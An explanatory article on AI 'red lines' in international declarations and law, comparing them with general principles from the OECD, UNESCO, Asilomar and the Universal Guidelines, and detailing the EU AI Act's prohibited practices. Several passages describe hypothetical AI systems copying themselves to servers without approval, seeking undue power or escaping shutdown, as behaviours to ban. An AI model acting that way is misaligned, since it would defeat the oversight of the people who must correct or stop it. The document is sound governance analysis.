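# Red lines in international AI declarations, compared with other AI principles

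## What a red line is and how it differs from a principle

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a red line is a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that its proposers consider unacceptable under any circumstances. Scientists, religious leaders, campaigners and some governments have proposed red lines, including bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, on weapons that kill without human judgement, and on building superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Red lines appear in open letters, declarations, treaties and laws, often next to AI principles. A principle is a general aim, such as fairness or transparency, that guides conduct and people weigh against other aims.

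The phrase "under any circumstances" comes from the campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definition for its survey of AI rules in places that host no leading AI developer.

### Degrees and breaches

Compare two sentences: "AI should be transparent" and "no AI system may copy itself without human approval".

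The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, includes a principle on transparency. It says that those who build or run AI systems should give meaningful information "appropriate to the context" and explain how a system reached its output "where feasible and useful". A bank that scores loan applicants with AI might publish a page about the model, tell each rejected applicant which factors counted, or let outside researchers inspect the whole system. Each step makes the bank more transparent but has a drawback, perhaps less privacy for its customers or weaker defences against fraud. The bank can stop at any of these steps and still claim to follow the principle, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

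The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere issued in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), includes a red line against AI systems copying themselves without human approval. An AI system that writes its own files to a rented server and starts running there has crossed this line unless a person approved it. A developer whose systems do this even once without approval has broken the red line, and years of good conduct do not offset it.

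Legal philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) argued that rules apply in an all-or-nothing way, while principles have weight and can lose to weightier ones. Later theorists described a principle as a command to achieve something as far as the facts and competing norms allow. On this view, a rule with an exception is still a rule if the exception is a yes-or-no matter, such as "without human approval", rather than a matter of degree, such as "where feasible".

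This distinction gets confused with a second one, between general and specific requirements. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares high-level requirements, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, with detailed ones, such as that developers must train models using a specified method. Detailed rules give developers more certainty and make regulators' work easier, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. High-level principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum. For frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), it recommends starting mainly with principles under close supervision and adding rules as regulators learn more.

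Rules can become outdated as AI changes, which gives some reason not to draw red lines early. This argument applies best to rules about method. A requirement to use today's training technique will age badly, whereas a ban on unapproved copying lets developers choose how to comply. The ban's definitions will still need updating, for example to settle what counts as a copy once systems routinely start other systems to help them. A red line needs to be both firm and specific. "AI must never be harmful" is firm but nearly useless, because nobody could tell which systems break it.

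Developers face the same choice when they decide how a model should behave. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained in January 2026 that it relies mostly on broad principles, which a model can apply to situations nobody foresaw. For a few especially high-stakes behaviours, it uses "hard constraints" that the model should never cross. Anthropic reasons that bright lines make conduct more predictable and easier to test, although they can produce bad results in unforeseen cases.

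### Uses and behaviours

A use red line bans something people might do with AI, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct or character. A behaviour red line bans something an AI system itself might do or be able to do. One example comes from *AI red lines*, a March 2025 World Economic Forum article to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others contributed. Under this red line, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user, must not spy on people through webcams, even if spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request.

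*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses impersonation as an example of a harm that can call for both a use red line and a behaviour red line. The use red line forbids a fraudster from using an AI system to imitate someone's voice. Courts can punish the fraudster afterwards, as they punish other misconduct. The behaviour red line requires that the system not claim to be human, no matter who instructs it to. The developer has to build in this constraint before release and show that it holds, including against users who search for prompts that get round it.

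This second duty is very demanding. The same post concedes that many developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given line, since nobody can fully trace why such a model produces a particular output. It argues that regulators should base the standard on what people need for their protection and leave developers to find a way of meeting it, as happens with nuclear power. Anyone who thinks the benefits of current models outweigh the risk will resist this, because the standard, applied strictly, would keep many of those models off the market.

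Lawmakers have mostly chosen to restrict uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed. Of these, 90 address a use, 24 address a capability (what a system can do, however people use it) and 13 address a harmful outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. The survey excludes the United States, China and everything military, so it does not describe the whole world. The pattern is unsurprising, though, because legislatures are used to regulating what people and companies do.

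### Thresholds and conditional prohibitions

Many texts set thresholds, which are levels of capability, computing power or risk at which a duty or a ban begins to apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2025 California law uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Developers who exceed either threshold take on extra duties, but the thresholds do not ban larger models.

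A conditional prohibition is a ban that ends once stated conditions are met. The Global Call's organisers point to an example in the safety framework of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. If a model reaches a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The critical level is the threshold that triggers the ban, and the safeguards are the condition for lifting it. Strictly speaking, such a clause is weaker than a red line because the activity may eventually go ahead. How much weaker depends largely on who decides whether the condition is met, which in this case is OpenAI itself.

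Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only an indirect measure of danger. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at a closed meeting in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records their worry that more efficient methods could produce dangerous capabilities with far less computing. Capability thresholds avoid that problem but are hard to set. Participants noted that AI systems already help to improve AI systems, and that this is a matter of degree, so any cut-off will look arbitrary to somebody.

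An arbitrary cut-off can still be useful, as speed limits are, but somebody has to choose the number. Schwab and colleagues found that no prohibition in their sample states a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report's contributors include people from Chinese technology companies and from universities in several countries.

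### Good and bad wording

The World Economic Forum says a workable red line should have three properties. The first is clarity, meaning that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. The second is obvious unacceptability, meaning that a violation does severe harm and plainly breaks social norms. The third is universality, meaning that the line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times. The Forum adds that a useful line should be hard enough to comply with that a simple filter on a system's output would not be sufficient.

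The ban on unapproved copying does well on all three. Copying is identifiable because files arrive on a machine, a program starts, and a record of approval either exists or doesn't. A system that spreads by itself may escape attempts to shut it down, which few people would defend. The act is also the same in every country. Some cases are unclear, such as an agent with general permission to launch helpers that run on the same model. The scientists in Beijing also forbade a system to "improve itself" without approval and assistance, and that half of the ban is much harder to apply, for the reason the London participants gave.

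Another line from Beijing does worse: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." The OECD site's post raises the question of whether this would cover a persuasive answer to a question, or a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task. It proposes a sharper version that prohibits a system from taking any action that leaves it substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. That version is better, but it might well rule out an agent installing a useful program. The behavior is obviously unacceptable only in extreme cases, such as a system seizing control of a power grid. The line is also less universal, because what counts as "undue" depends on local expectations.

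A red line can be badly worded even when the danger behind it is real. The Forum's list of candidates includes a ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction. Nearly everyone would support this ban, but the Forum admits that it lacks clarity, since what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. Defamation and discrimination fail as red lines because the law on them varies from country to country. One remedy in the OECD site's post is to define what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrow the grey area case by case. Some of the London participants saw a risk in asking for too much precision. If regulators wait for quantifiable proof that a system manipulates people, they may never act, because psychological harm often appears late and differs from person to person.

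### Kinds of text and their force

The legal effect of a prohibition depends on the kind of text it appears in, so a reader can infer little about that effect from the wording. A prohibition in a binding text creates a legal duty.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Anyone who gathers signatures | None | Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 |
| Scientists' statement | Researchers, often after a meeting | None | Beijing statement, 2024 |
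| Intergovernmental recommendation | Member states of an international organisation | Not binding, but states should do their best to follow it | OECD recommendation, 2019 |
| Political declaration | Governments that choose to join | Not binding; a political promise | Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 |
| Treaty | States that negotiate it | Binding on the states that become parties | Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since 2024 |
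| Statute | A legislature | Binding on the people and companies it covers | EU AI Act, 2024 |

An open letter and a scientists' statement have the same legal standing. A scientists' statement can add technical authority, and sometimes wording close enough to a test for engineers to use. Among governments, small differences in form matter a good deal. The OECD's council can adopt a "decision", which binds every member that does not abstain, or a "recommendation", which is not binding. For AI, it chose a recommendation. A treaty binds states, so it usually affects a company only after a state has written the terms into national law.

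Strictly worded provisions often lack legal force. Schwab and colleagues mapped both prohibitions and other provisions, and 22 per cent of the total are in binding law. Emirati texts, which include ethics guidelines, contain more of the prohibitions on capabilities than texts from any other jurisdiction in the sample. An absolute prohibition in a set of guidelines may constrain a developer less than a statutory prohibition with exceptions.

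### Five questions to put to any text

1. What is forbidden? The answer should name an act or a capability, and a reader should be able to describe a case that would break the line.

2. Who is bound? It may be states, developers, the people who use a system, or nobody. A ban on a behaviour has little effect if it binds only users, who cannot redesign the system.

3. What exception or release condition applies? National security is a common exception. A release condition also needs somebody with the authority to decide that it has been satisfied.

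4. How would a breach be detected? Of the 127 prohibitions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues, 56 per cent are silent on who would notice one. Where a text does address detection, it mostly leaves the regulated party to monitor itself. Absolute bans do worst, with 27 of 39 naming no means of detection. The alternative is verification, which means checking by someone other than the party concerned.

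5. What follows a breach? It could be a fine, a forced shutdown, exclusion from a market or only criticism. For a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system, a penalty afterwards would come too late, so what matters there is whether anyone has the power to stop the system before release.

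## Early AI principles and the few prohibitions in them

In the late 2010s and early 2020s, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners wrote well over a hundred statements on how people should build and use AI. Most forbid nothing, but a few contain a sentence or two phrased as a ban. The exact wording of these sentences matters because officials and journalists have made large claims about some of them.

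### The OECD principles

The OECD's Recommendation is the standard statement of AI principles, mostly because so many governments back it. According to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD's 36 members at the time signed up in May 2019, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the text. The Recommendation centres on five "values-based" principles. The wording below comes from the current version, which the OECD revised in May 2024.

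| Principle | Operative words | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainability and well-being | Everyone with a stake in AI "should proactively engage in responsible stewardship" | "in pursuit of beneficial outcomes" |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | AI actors "should respect" these values and "should implement mechanisms and safeguards" | "appropriate to the context" |
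| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors "should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure" | "consistent with the state of art" |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe" | no "unreasonable" risks |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors "should be accountable" and "should ensure traceability" | "based on their roles, the context" |

The principles use "should" with every verb, and nearly every demand includes a phrase that lets the reader adjust it. For example, a city that wants face recognition in its railway stations should respect privacy and put suitable safeguards in place under principle 1.2, but the principle does not prohibit the cameras.

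The OECD intended this because it wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". Its expert group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions and universities would also probably have struggled to agree on a list of bans.

The 2024 revision of the OECD AI Principles added the provision that comes closest to a limit. Principle 1.4 now calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing "undue harm". These mechanisms are useful, but the principle doesn't require anyone to use them.

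### Two sentences in the UNESCO Recommendation

The United Nations agency for education, science and culture went further. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted on 23 November 2021, contains two sentences that come close to red lines:

- Paragraph 26: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes."
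- Paragraph 36: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems."

Both sentences were added late. In September 2020, UNESCO sent its members a first draft by 24 independent experts. Paragraph 26 of that draft (UNESCO, 2020) called for a "final human determination" in life-and-death matters but did not mention scoring or surveillance, and paragraph 36 lacked its last sentence. The new sentences were added over the next fourteen months, while governments commented and negotiated. This is a little surprising, since negotiation tends to weaken a text, as it may have done elsewhere in this one. The draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises, but the adopted list uses the milder "dual use", a term for technology with both civilian and military applications.

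The sentence on scoring and surveillance has no stated exception, which puts it nearer to a red line than anything from the OECD. But it says "should not", which is weaker than the wording earlier in the same paragraph that the use of an AI method "must not violate or abuse human rights". The text also doesn't define "social scoring" or "mass surveillance", so readers could disagree about whether a tax office's fraud rating counts as the first or a city's camera network as the second. Paragraph 11 warns of tensions between the principles and recommends a "contextual assessment" that takes proportionality into account, which a government could cite to defend a surveillance programme.

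The sentence on life and death is looser. "As a rule" allows exceptions without naming any, and the same paragraph says people may choose to cede control "in limited contexts". An automatic emergency brake is presumably one such case. The text is stricter about medicine. Under paragraph 123, governments should ensure that humans always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

Paragraph 57 explicitly uses the word "prohibit". Under it, governments should assess their own AI systems and prohibit any use that would violate their human rights obligations, which means the government that wants a system also judges it.

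The Recommendation asks states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), Russia proposed that phrase, several states replied that everyone already understood the text to be non-binding, and the meeting accepted the phrase anyway. The lack of legal force may have helped to keep the language firm. Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to mention domestic legislation, but a large majority refused, partly on the ground that the document was not binding. Delegates used a similar argument against softening the passage on businesses.

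### Have 193 states banned social scoring?

UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) said that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" social scoring and mass surveillance. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* also used the word "bans" and quoted Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge of the work, calling such technologies invasive. This wording easily leads to the common claim that 193 states have prohibited these uses.

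In 2021, UNESCO's members, then 193 states, adopted a voluntary recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The General Conference adopted the text by acclamation, so no state signed or ratified it, or took on a duty to change its laws. The United Nations also has 193 members, so the number can suggest that every country in the world took part, but UNESCO's membership included Palestine and did not include the United States.

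The United States followed the 2021 negotiations as a non-member observer. It had announced its departure from UNESCO in 2017 and rejoined in 2023, two years after the text was adopted without a vote. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) reports the White House's reasons, which were unrelated to AI and included UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes" and its admission of Palestine. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) gives the exit date as 31 December 2026, so the country is still a member in early December 2026.

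Its departure changes little in law, because the Recommendation was already voluntary. But the country where several leading AI developers are based will no longer belong to the organisation that promotes the text.

### The Universal Guidelines and the duty to terminate

Campaigners had already written firmer language in the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, which The Public Voice released in Brussels in October 2018. The Public Voice is a civil society coalition founded by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. Of the twelve guidelines, two are rights, eight are obligations and two are prohibitions.

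One prohibition reads, "No institution shall establish or maintain a secret profiling system." The other forbids national governments to keep "a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents", which the guidelines call unitary scoring. Both prohibitions use "shall", and breaches are easy to describe. For example, a ministry would breach the second if it gave each resident one number and used it to decide on housing, travel and school places.

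The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) explains that the guidelines ban governments from giving each person a single score because such a score fixes the person's prospects in many areas of life at once. The ban covers only governments because competition and regulation might restrain a private score, while nothing comparable restrains a state's. That argument is weak where one company dominates. For example, if every landlord checks the same private database, a tenant can't avoid it by going to another landlord.

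A September 2018 draft on EPIC's website had broader bans than the final version. It forbade any "secret profile on an individual", which would have banned ordinary undercover police investigations. It also forbade governments to keep "a score" on anyone, which, read literally, includes national exam marks. The final wording is better because it is narrower. Red lines often improve when someone notices a harmless case that the first version would have banned.

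The last guideline, the termination obligation, changed in the opposite direction. The draft required an institution to terminate an AI system "if it will lose control of the system". In the final version, the duty arises once human control "is no longer possible". This works for most systems. For example, officials who can no longer explain or correct a model that flags welfare fraud can still switch it off. But in a true loss of control, the duty begins only when nobody can carry it out. The draft would have required institutions to act on a prediction that they would lose control, which is harder to judge but leaves time to act. The OECD's later clause on override mechanisms would also help, since an institution can't terminate a system without a working means of doing so.

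The guidelines have no legal force, though the coalition wanted legislators to write them into national law and treaties. EPIC (2018) submitted them to the US National Science Foundation three days after their release, in comments on the government's AI research strategy. The guidelines also provide no way to detect violations, which matters most for secret profiling because outsiders are unlikely to notice it. They require the institution behind an AI system to make itself known to the public, but an institution that profiles people in secret will presumably ignore that requirement too.

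### Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) address concerns about more powerful systems than the OECD or UNESCO had in mind. The 23 principles came out of a conference that year at Asilomar in California, which brought together AI researchers and people from economics, law and philosophy. The institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, coordinated the work, and 5,720 people have signed the principles.

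Principle 22 covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones, and systems that copy themselves. If either process could rapidly increase the quality or number of systems, the systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The principles rarely use "must", but this one still permits the activity. It doesn't specify the measures or who decides whether they are strict enough. The Beijing scientists' ban on unapproved copying, seven years later, was much firmer.

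Principle 18 reads in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It contains no objection to the weapons themselves. Because an arms race involves at least two sides, no single government can be definitively shown to have broken the principle. Each can build the weapons and blame its rival for the race. Principle 5, which says developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, has a similar problem.

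Principle 16 lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", with no exception for matters of life and death. UNESCO's paragraph 36 is stricter on such matters, although its wording is hedged.

Principle 23 is worded the most like a ban. Under it, superintelligence "should only be developed" to serve ethical ideals that most people share, and everyone should gain from it, not just one state or organisation. The word "only" makes this a conditional prohibition in form, but it is nearly useless as a test because every company that builds such a system will say that it serves humanity. The institute adopted firmer wording in September 2025, when it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until stated conditions are met.

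### What the surveys counted

By this time there were enough of these documents for researchers to study them as a group. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* lists 167, from organizations including hospital doctors' associations, consultancies and ministries. Two academic surveys looked at what such documents have in common.

For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena searched systematically for guidelines, coded 84 of them by hand, and sorted the contents into eleven principles. For *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues chose 36 prominent documents, including the OECD principles, Asilomar and the Universal Guidelines, and sorted the contents into eight themes. Five of the principles roughly correspond to five of the themes.

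| Theme | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness or justice | 68 (81%) | 100% |
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 94% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 60 (71%) | 97% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety and security | 60 (71%) | 81% |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 97% |

Fjeld and colleagues also found human control of technology in 69 per cent of their documents. Jobin and colleagues found dignity in only 13 of their 84 texts and solidarity in only 6, and no principle appeared in all 84.

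The gap between the privacy figures is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of these percentages. Fjeld and colleagues picked well-known texts and counted a theme as present if a document contained any one of several related principles, which raises the percentages. More important for red lines, all nineteen categories in the two surveys are aims, so a flat ban on secret profiling counts the same as a promise to take privacy seriously.

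### The same words with different meanings

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents used the same terms but differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, who should apply them and how.

The UNESCO negotiations offer unusually direct evidence of this, because delegates asked the rapporteur to record their reservations. States agreed on a "multi-stakeholder" approach to data protection, but Iran recorded that it understood the term as used in a 2005 UN document on the information society. States also agreed to protect whistle-blowers, but Russia and Iran noted that their laws contain no such category, which would make the provision meaningless in those countries. The UNESCO report contains no reservation about social scoring or mass surveillance, although the members included governments with very large surveillance programmes. It seems likelier that each of those governments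 understood "mass surveillance" as something other governments do than that they meant to close their own programmes.

Principle 17 of the Asilomar AI Principles requires that control of advanced AI improve "the social and civic processes on which the health of society depends". The essay *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* argues that people disagree about what a healthy society is, so in practice the public has to trust the technology elite to interpret the principle fairly. It proposes making developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work.

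Other critics suspect that the vagueness benefits the signatories. *AI Ethics beyond Compliance* (Vestrucci, Lumbreras and Weir, 2025) describes a persistent concern about "ethics washing", in which companies and institutions use ethical language to protect their reputations while changing little. In the same journal issue, the philosopher Luka Perušić repeats the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to "a bicycle brake on an international airplane".

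This criticism is strong if principles stand alone, but weaker if governments use them to agree on terms before they legislate. A regulator writing a rule on explainability is better off if thirty other countries already use the word in roughly the same sense.

### From principles to practice

Both organisations can cite some results. The OECD (2024) reviewed its Recommendation after five years, concluded that governments were implementing it, and described it as a significant reference for national policy. However, the OECD was assessing its own work, and "implementing" a principle can mean anything from passing a statute to adding a paragraph to a national strategy.

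ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10*, a 2024 page from the UN's telecommunications agency, states that more than 50 countries are implementing UNESCO's Recommendation. It also claims that the Recommendation "mandates" ethical conduct by developers, which a voluntary text cannot do. The countries are using tools such as UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which helps a government find out how well prepared its laws, institutions and infrastructure are for AI. That may be valuable, particularly for countries with little capacity of their own, but a government can complete the assessment and continue social scoring of its citizens. Paragraph 131 of the Recommendation leaves member states to monitor their own policies, "according to their specific conditions", and UNESCO has no power to inspect them.

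The best evidence that principles shape law is the spread of the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use it in their laws, regulations or guidance. A law on AI has to specify what it covers, and companies that operate in many countries benefit when these definitions match. Agreeing on a definition is therefore a real achievement, but it does not prohibit any use of AI.

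Social scoring looks like a better example. The Universal Guidelines opposed a version of it in 2018, UNESCO did so in 2021, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 banned it in binding law. The dates don't support a simple sequence in which each document borrowed from the one before, because the European Commission proposed its ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted theirs. Lawmakers and diplomats were probably responding to the same public debate. The campaigners of 2018 had helped to start that debate, much of which was about China's social credit experiments.

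## Prohibited AI practices in European law

Article 5 of the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) bans ten uses of AI across the European Union. Eight of the bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025, and the other two since 2 December 2026.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. A company may sell a "high-risk" system, such as software that scores loan applicants, if it meets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Meeting such requirements does not make the practices in Article 5 legal. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on the article, calls this a top-down approach, because the legislators assessed the risk themselves instead of leaving others to do so case by case. A red line should work this way, with the risk assessed before any case arises. However, several of the bans contain words like "significant"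 and "disproportionate", which leave regulators and courts to assess part of the risk in each case.

### The ten bans

Most of the bans cover placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it. They bind providers, who develop and supply systems, and deployers, who use them for anything beyond private purposes. The table condenses the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site run by the Future of Life Institute, and adds the two bans from 2026.

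| Point | Banned practice | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating people through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | The technique must aim at or cause a material distortion of behaviour, impair an informed decision, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm |
| (b) | Exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Same tests of distorted behaviour and significant harm |
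| (c) | Social scoring | The score must lead to worse treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or in an unrelated context |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits; support for a human assessment based on facts about a crime stays legal |
| (e) | Building face recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV | The scraping must be untargeted; no exception |
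| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Exception for medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
| (h) | Real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces | Bans only the use, with three exceptions |
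| (ba) | Making realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person | Only without that person's explicit consent |
| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material | Exception where national law provides a defence, for example for criminal investigators |

The ban on scraping facial images is the closest to a red line in the strict sense. Once an authority has shown that a company collected the images indiscriminately to build a face recognition database, the company has no further defence. The ban on manipulation is much harder to enforce. A shopping app that shows a false countdown to hurry its customers is deceptive, but if each customer loses only a few euros, the harm may not be significant enough for the ban to apply.

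Some of the limits are rather arbitrary. Point (f) prohibits a call centre from using software to detect irritation in its employees' voices, but not in callers' voices.

Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines. The maximum is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The higher of the two applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. This is a weakness because police forces and welfare offices are the most likely users of several of the banned systems.

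### The additions of 2026

The two newest bans come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of it simplifies or delays parts of the AI Act, but its preamble cites an urgent need to prohibit "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people.

A provider can break these bans in two ways. The first is to offer a system intended for making such material. The second, which covers general image generators, is to offer a system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without making significant technical changes. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so accidental output doesn't count. Brightening an existing intimate picture doesn't count either, because it exposes nothing new.

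The rule for general image generators comes close to a behaviour red line, because the developer has to control what the system does before releasing it, but it is still a matter of degree. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A developer may therefore comply even if its good filter occasionally fails. The preamble adds that the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical capability itself.

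### Social scoring in full

At its simplest, social scoring means turning information about how a person lives into a score and treating the person better or worse because of it. UNESCO could leave the term undefined because its text is voluntary. A law with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's turnover needs a definition, partly because banks, insurers and schools score people in ways that most of the public accepts.

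Article 5 bans AI systems for evaluating or classifying people over time "based on their social behaviour or known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". The ban applies if the score leads to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment" that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

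The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to read this. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. On the Commission's reading, an authority has to prove all of the following:

1. Somebody placed the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it. A tool that a public body builds for itself counts.
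2. The system evaluates or classifies people. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Scores for companies are generally outside the ban.
3. The data spans a period of time. A single rating based on one specific situation is normally not enough.
4. The score rests on social behaviour or personal characteristics. Both terms are broad: the first includes paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and the second includes income, address and type of car.
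5. The score leads to worse treatment, or could do so. It needn't be the only cause, but it has to play a sufficiently important part. No actual damage is necessary, so singling a person out for extra fraud checks is enough.
6. The treatment is in an unrelated context, or it is unjustified or disproportionate.

Suppose a city's housing office buys software that rates applicants for social housing. For two years the software collects data on overdue library books, complaints from neighbours, social media posts and the hours at which people use the internet. It labels each applicant "reliable" or "unreliable", and officials nearly always move the unreliable ones to the bottom of the waiting list. This is illegal under European law because the software classifies people by their behaviour over time, and the label largely decides how long they wait for a home. The data comes from places unrelated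 to housing need, such as libraries and social media, and years without a home is a disproportionate penalty for behaviour such as returning library books late. Either the unrelated data or the disproportionate penalty would be enough to make this use illegal. It remains illegal even if an official signs each decision, because the label carries so much weight. The software company is also liable for selling the system.

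Suppose a credit union uses AI to score loan applicants on their income, current debts and five years of repayments. It charges applicants with low scores more interest and turns a few away. The first five elements are present, since repaying debts is social behaviour and a refused loan is unfavourable treatment. The sixth is missing because the credit union uses financial data for a lending decision, and a higher rate is proportionate to a higher risk of default. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles by a data protection think tank, notes that such credit scoring typically counts as high-risk rather than prohibited. Under the 2026 amendments, most duties for high-risk systems of this kind apply from December 2027.

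The credit union could lose this protection if it added data on its customers' friends or health. Real agencies have been in situations similar to the housing office's. The Commission's examples of banned scoring include a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from details such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse.

The legal ban is much narrower than the general idea of social scoring. But it covers private companies as well as governments, and in this respect it is wider than the Universal Guidelines and the Commission's first draft of 2021. It could therefore apply to a tenant-scoring database that landlords share.

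### Live face recognition by the police

Point (h) concerns systems that identify people from a distance as they pass, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. The police may use them in public spaces only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing persons or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
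- to find a suspect in one of the serious offences that the Act lists, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a member state must first pass a law that permits the use, and it may choose not to. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a court or independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete all data and results. They may look only for the person they are targeting, and no decision with an adverse legal effect on someone can be based only on the system's output.

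Amnesty International, Access Now and European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, had wanted a complete ban. The European Parliament voted for one in June 2023, but national governments insisted on exceptions. Nathalie Smuha's introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* says that negotiators disagreed on many fronts and reached a compromise that December. In the Act's preamble, the legislators justify the exceptions by weighing the risks against the public interest, which a red line is supposed to rule out. They reason that live identification can make a large part of the population feel constantly watched and deter people from protesting, but that the public interest outweighs these risks in a few narrow situations.

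Critics reply that the exceptions undo much of the ban. To find one kidnapped child in a railway station, the police have to scan everyone who walks through it, and the cameras and software remain afterwards. The ban also covers only live identification. Running recorded footage through the same software a day later is legal under looser conditions, though it can identify who attended a demonstration just as well. Requiring a court's permission answers some of this criticism, but only in countries where courts examine requests carefully and the police disclose every use.

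An early test came in 2025, when Hungary's parliament allowed the police to use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings. Budapest Pride was the obvious target. Rights groups argued that this broke Article 5, because attending a banned march is a petty offence, far below the four-year threshold. The dispute was partly about whether checking still images soon after an event counts as "real-time".

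### Military and national-security uses

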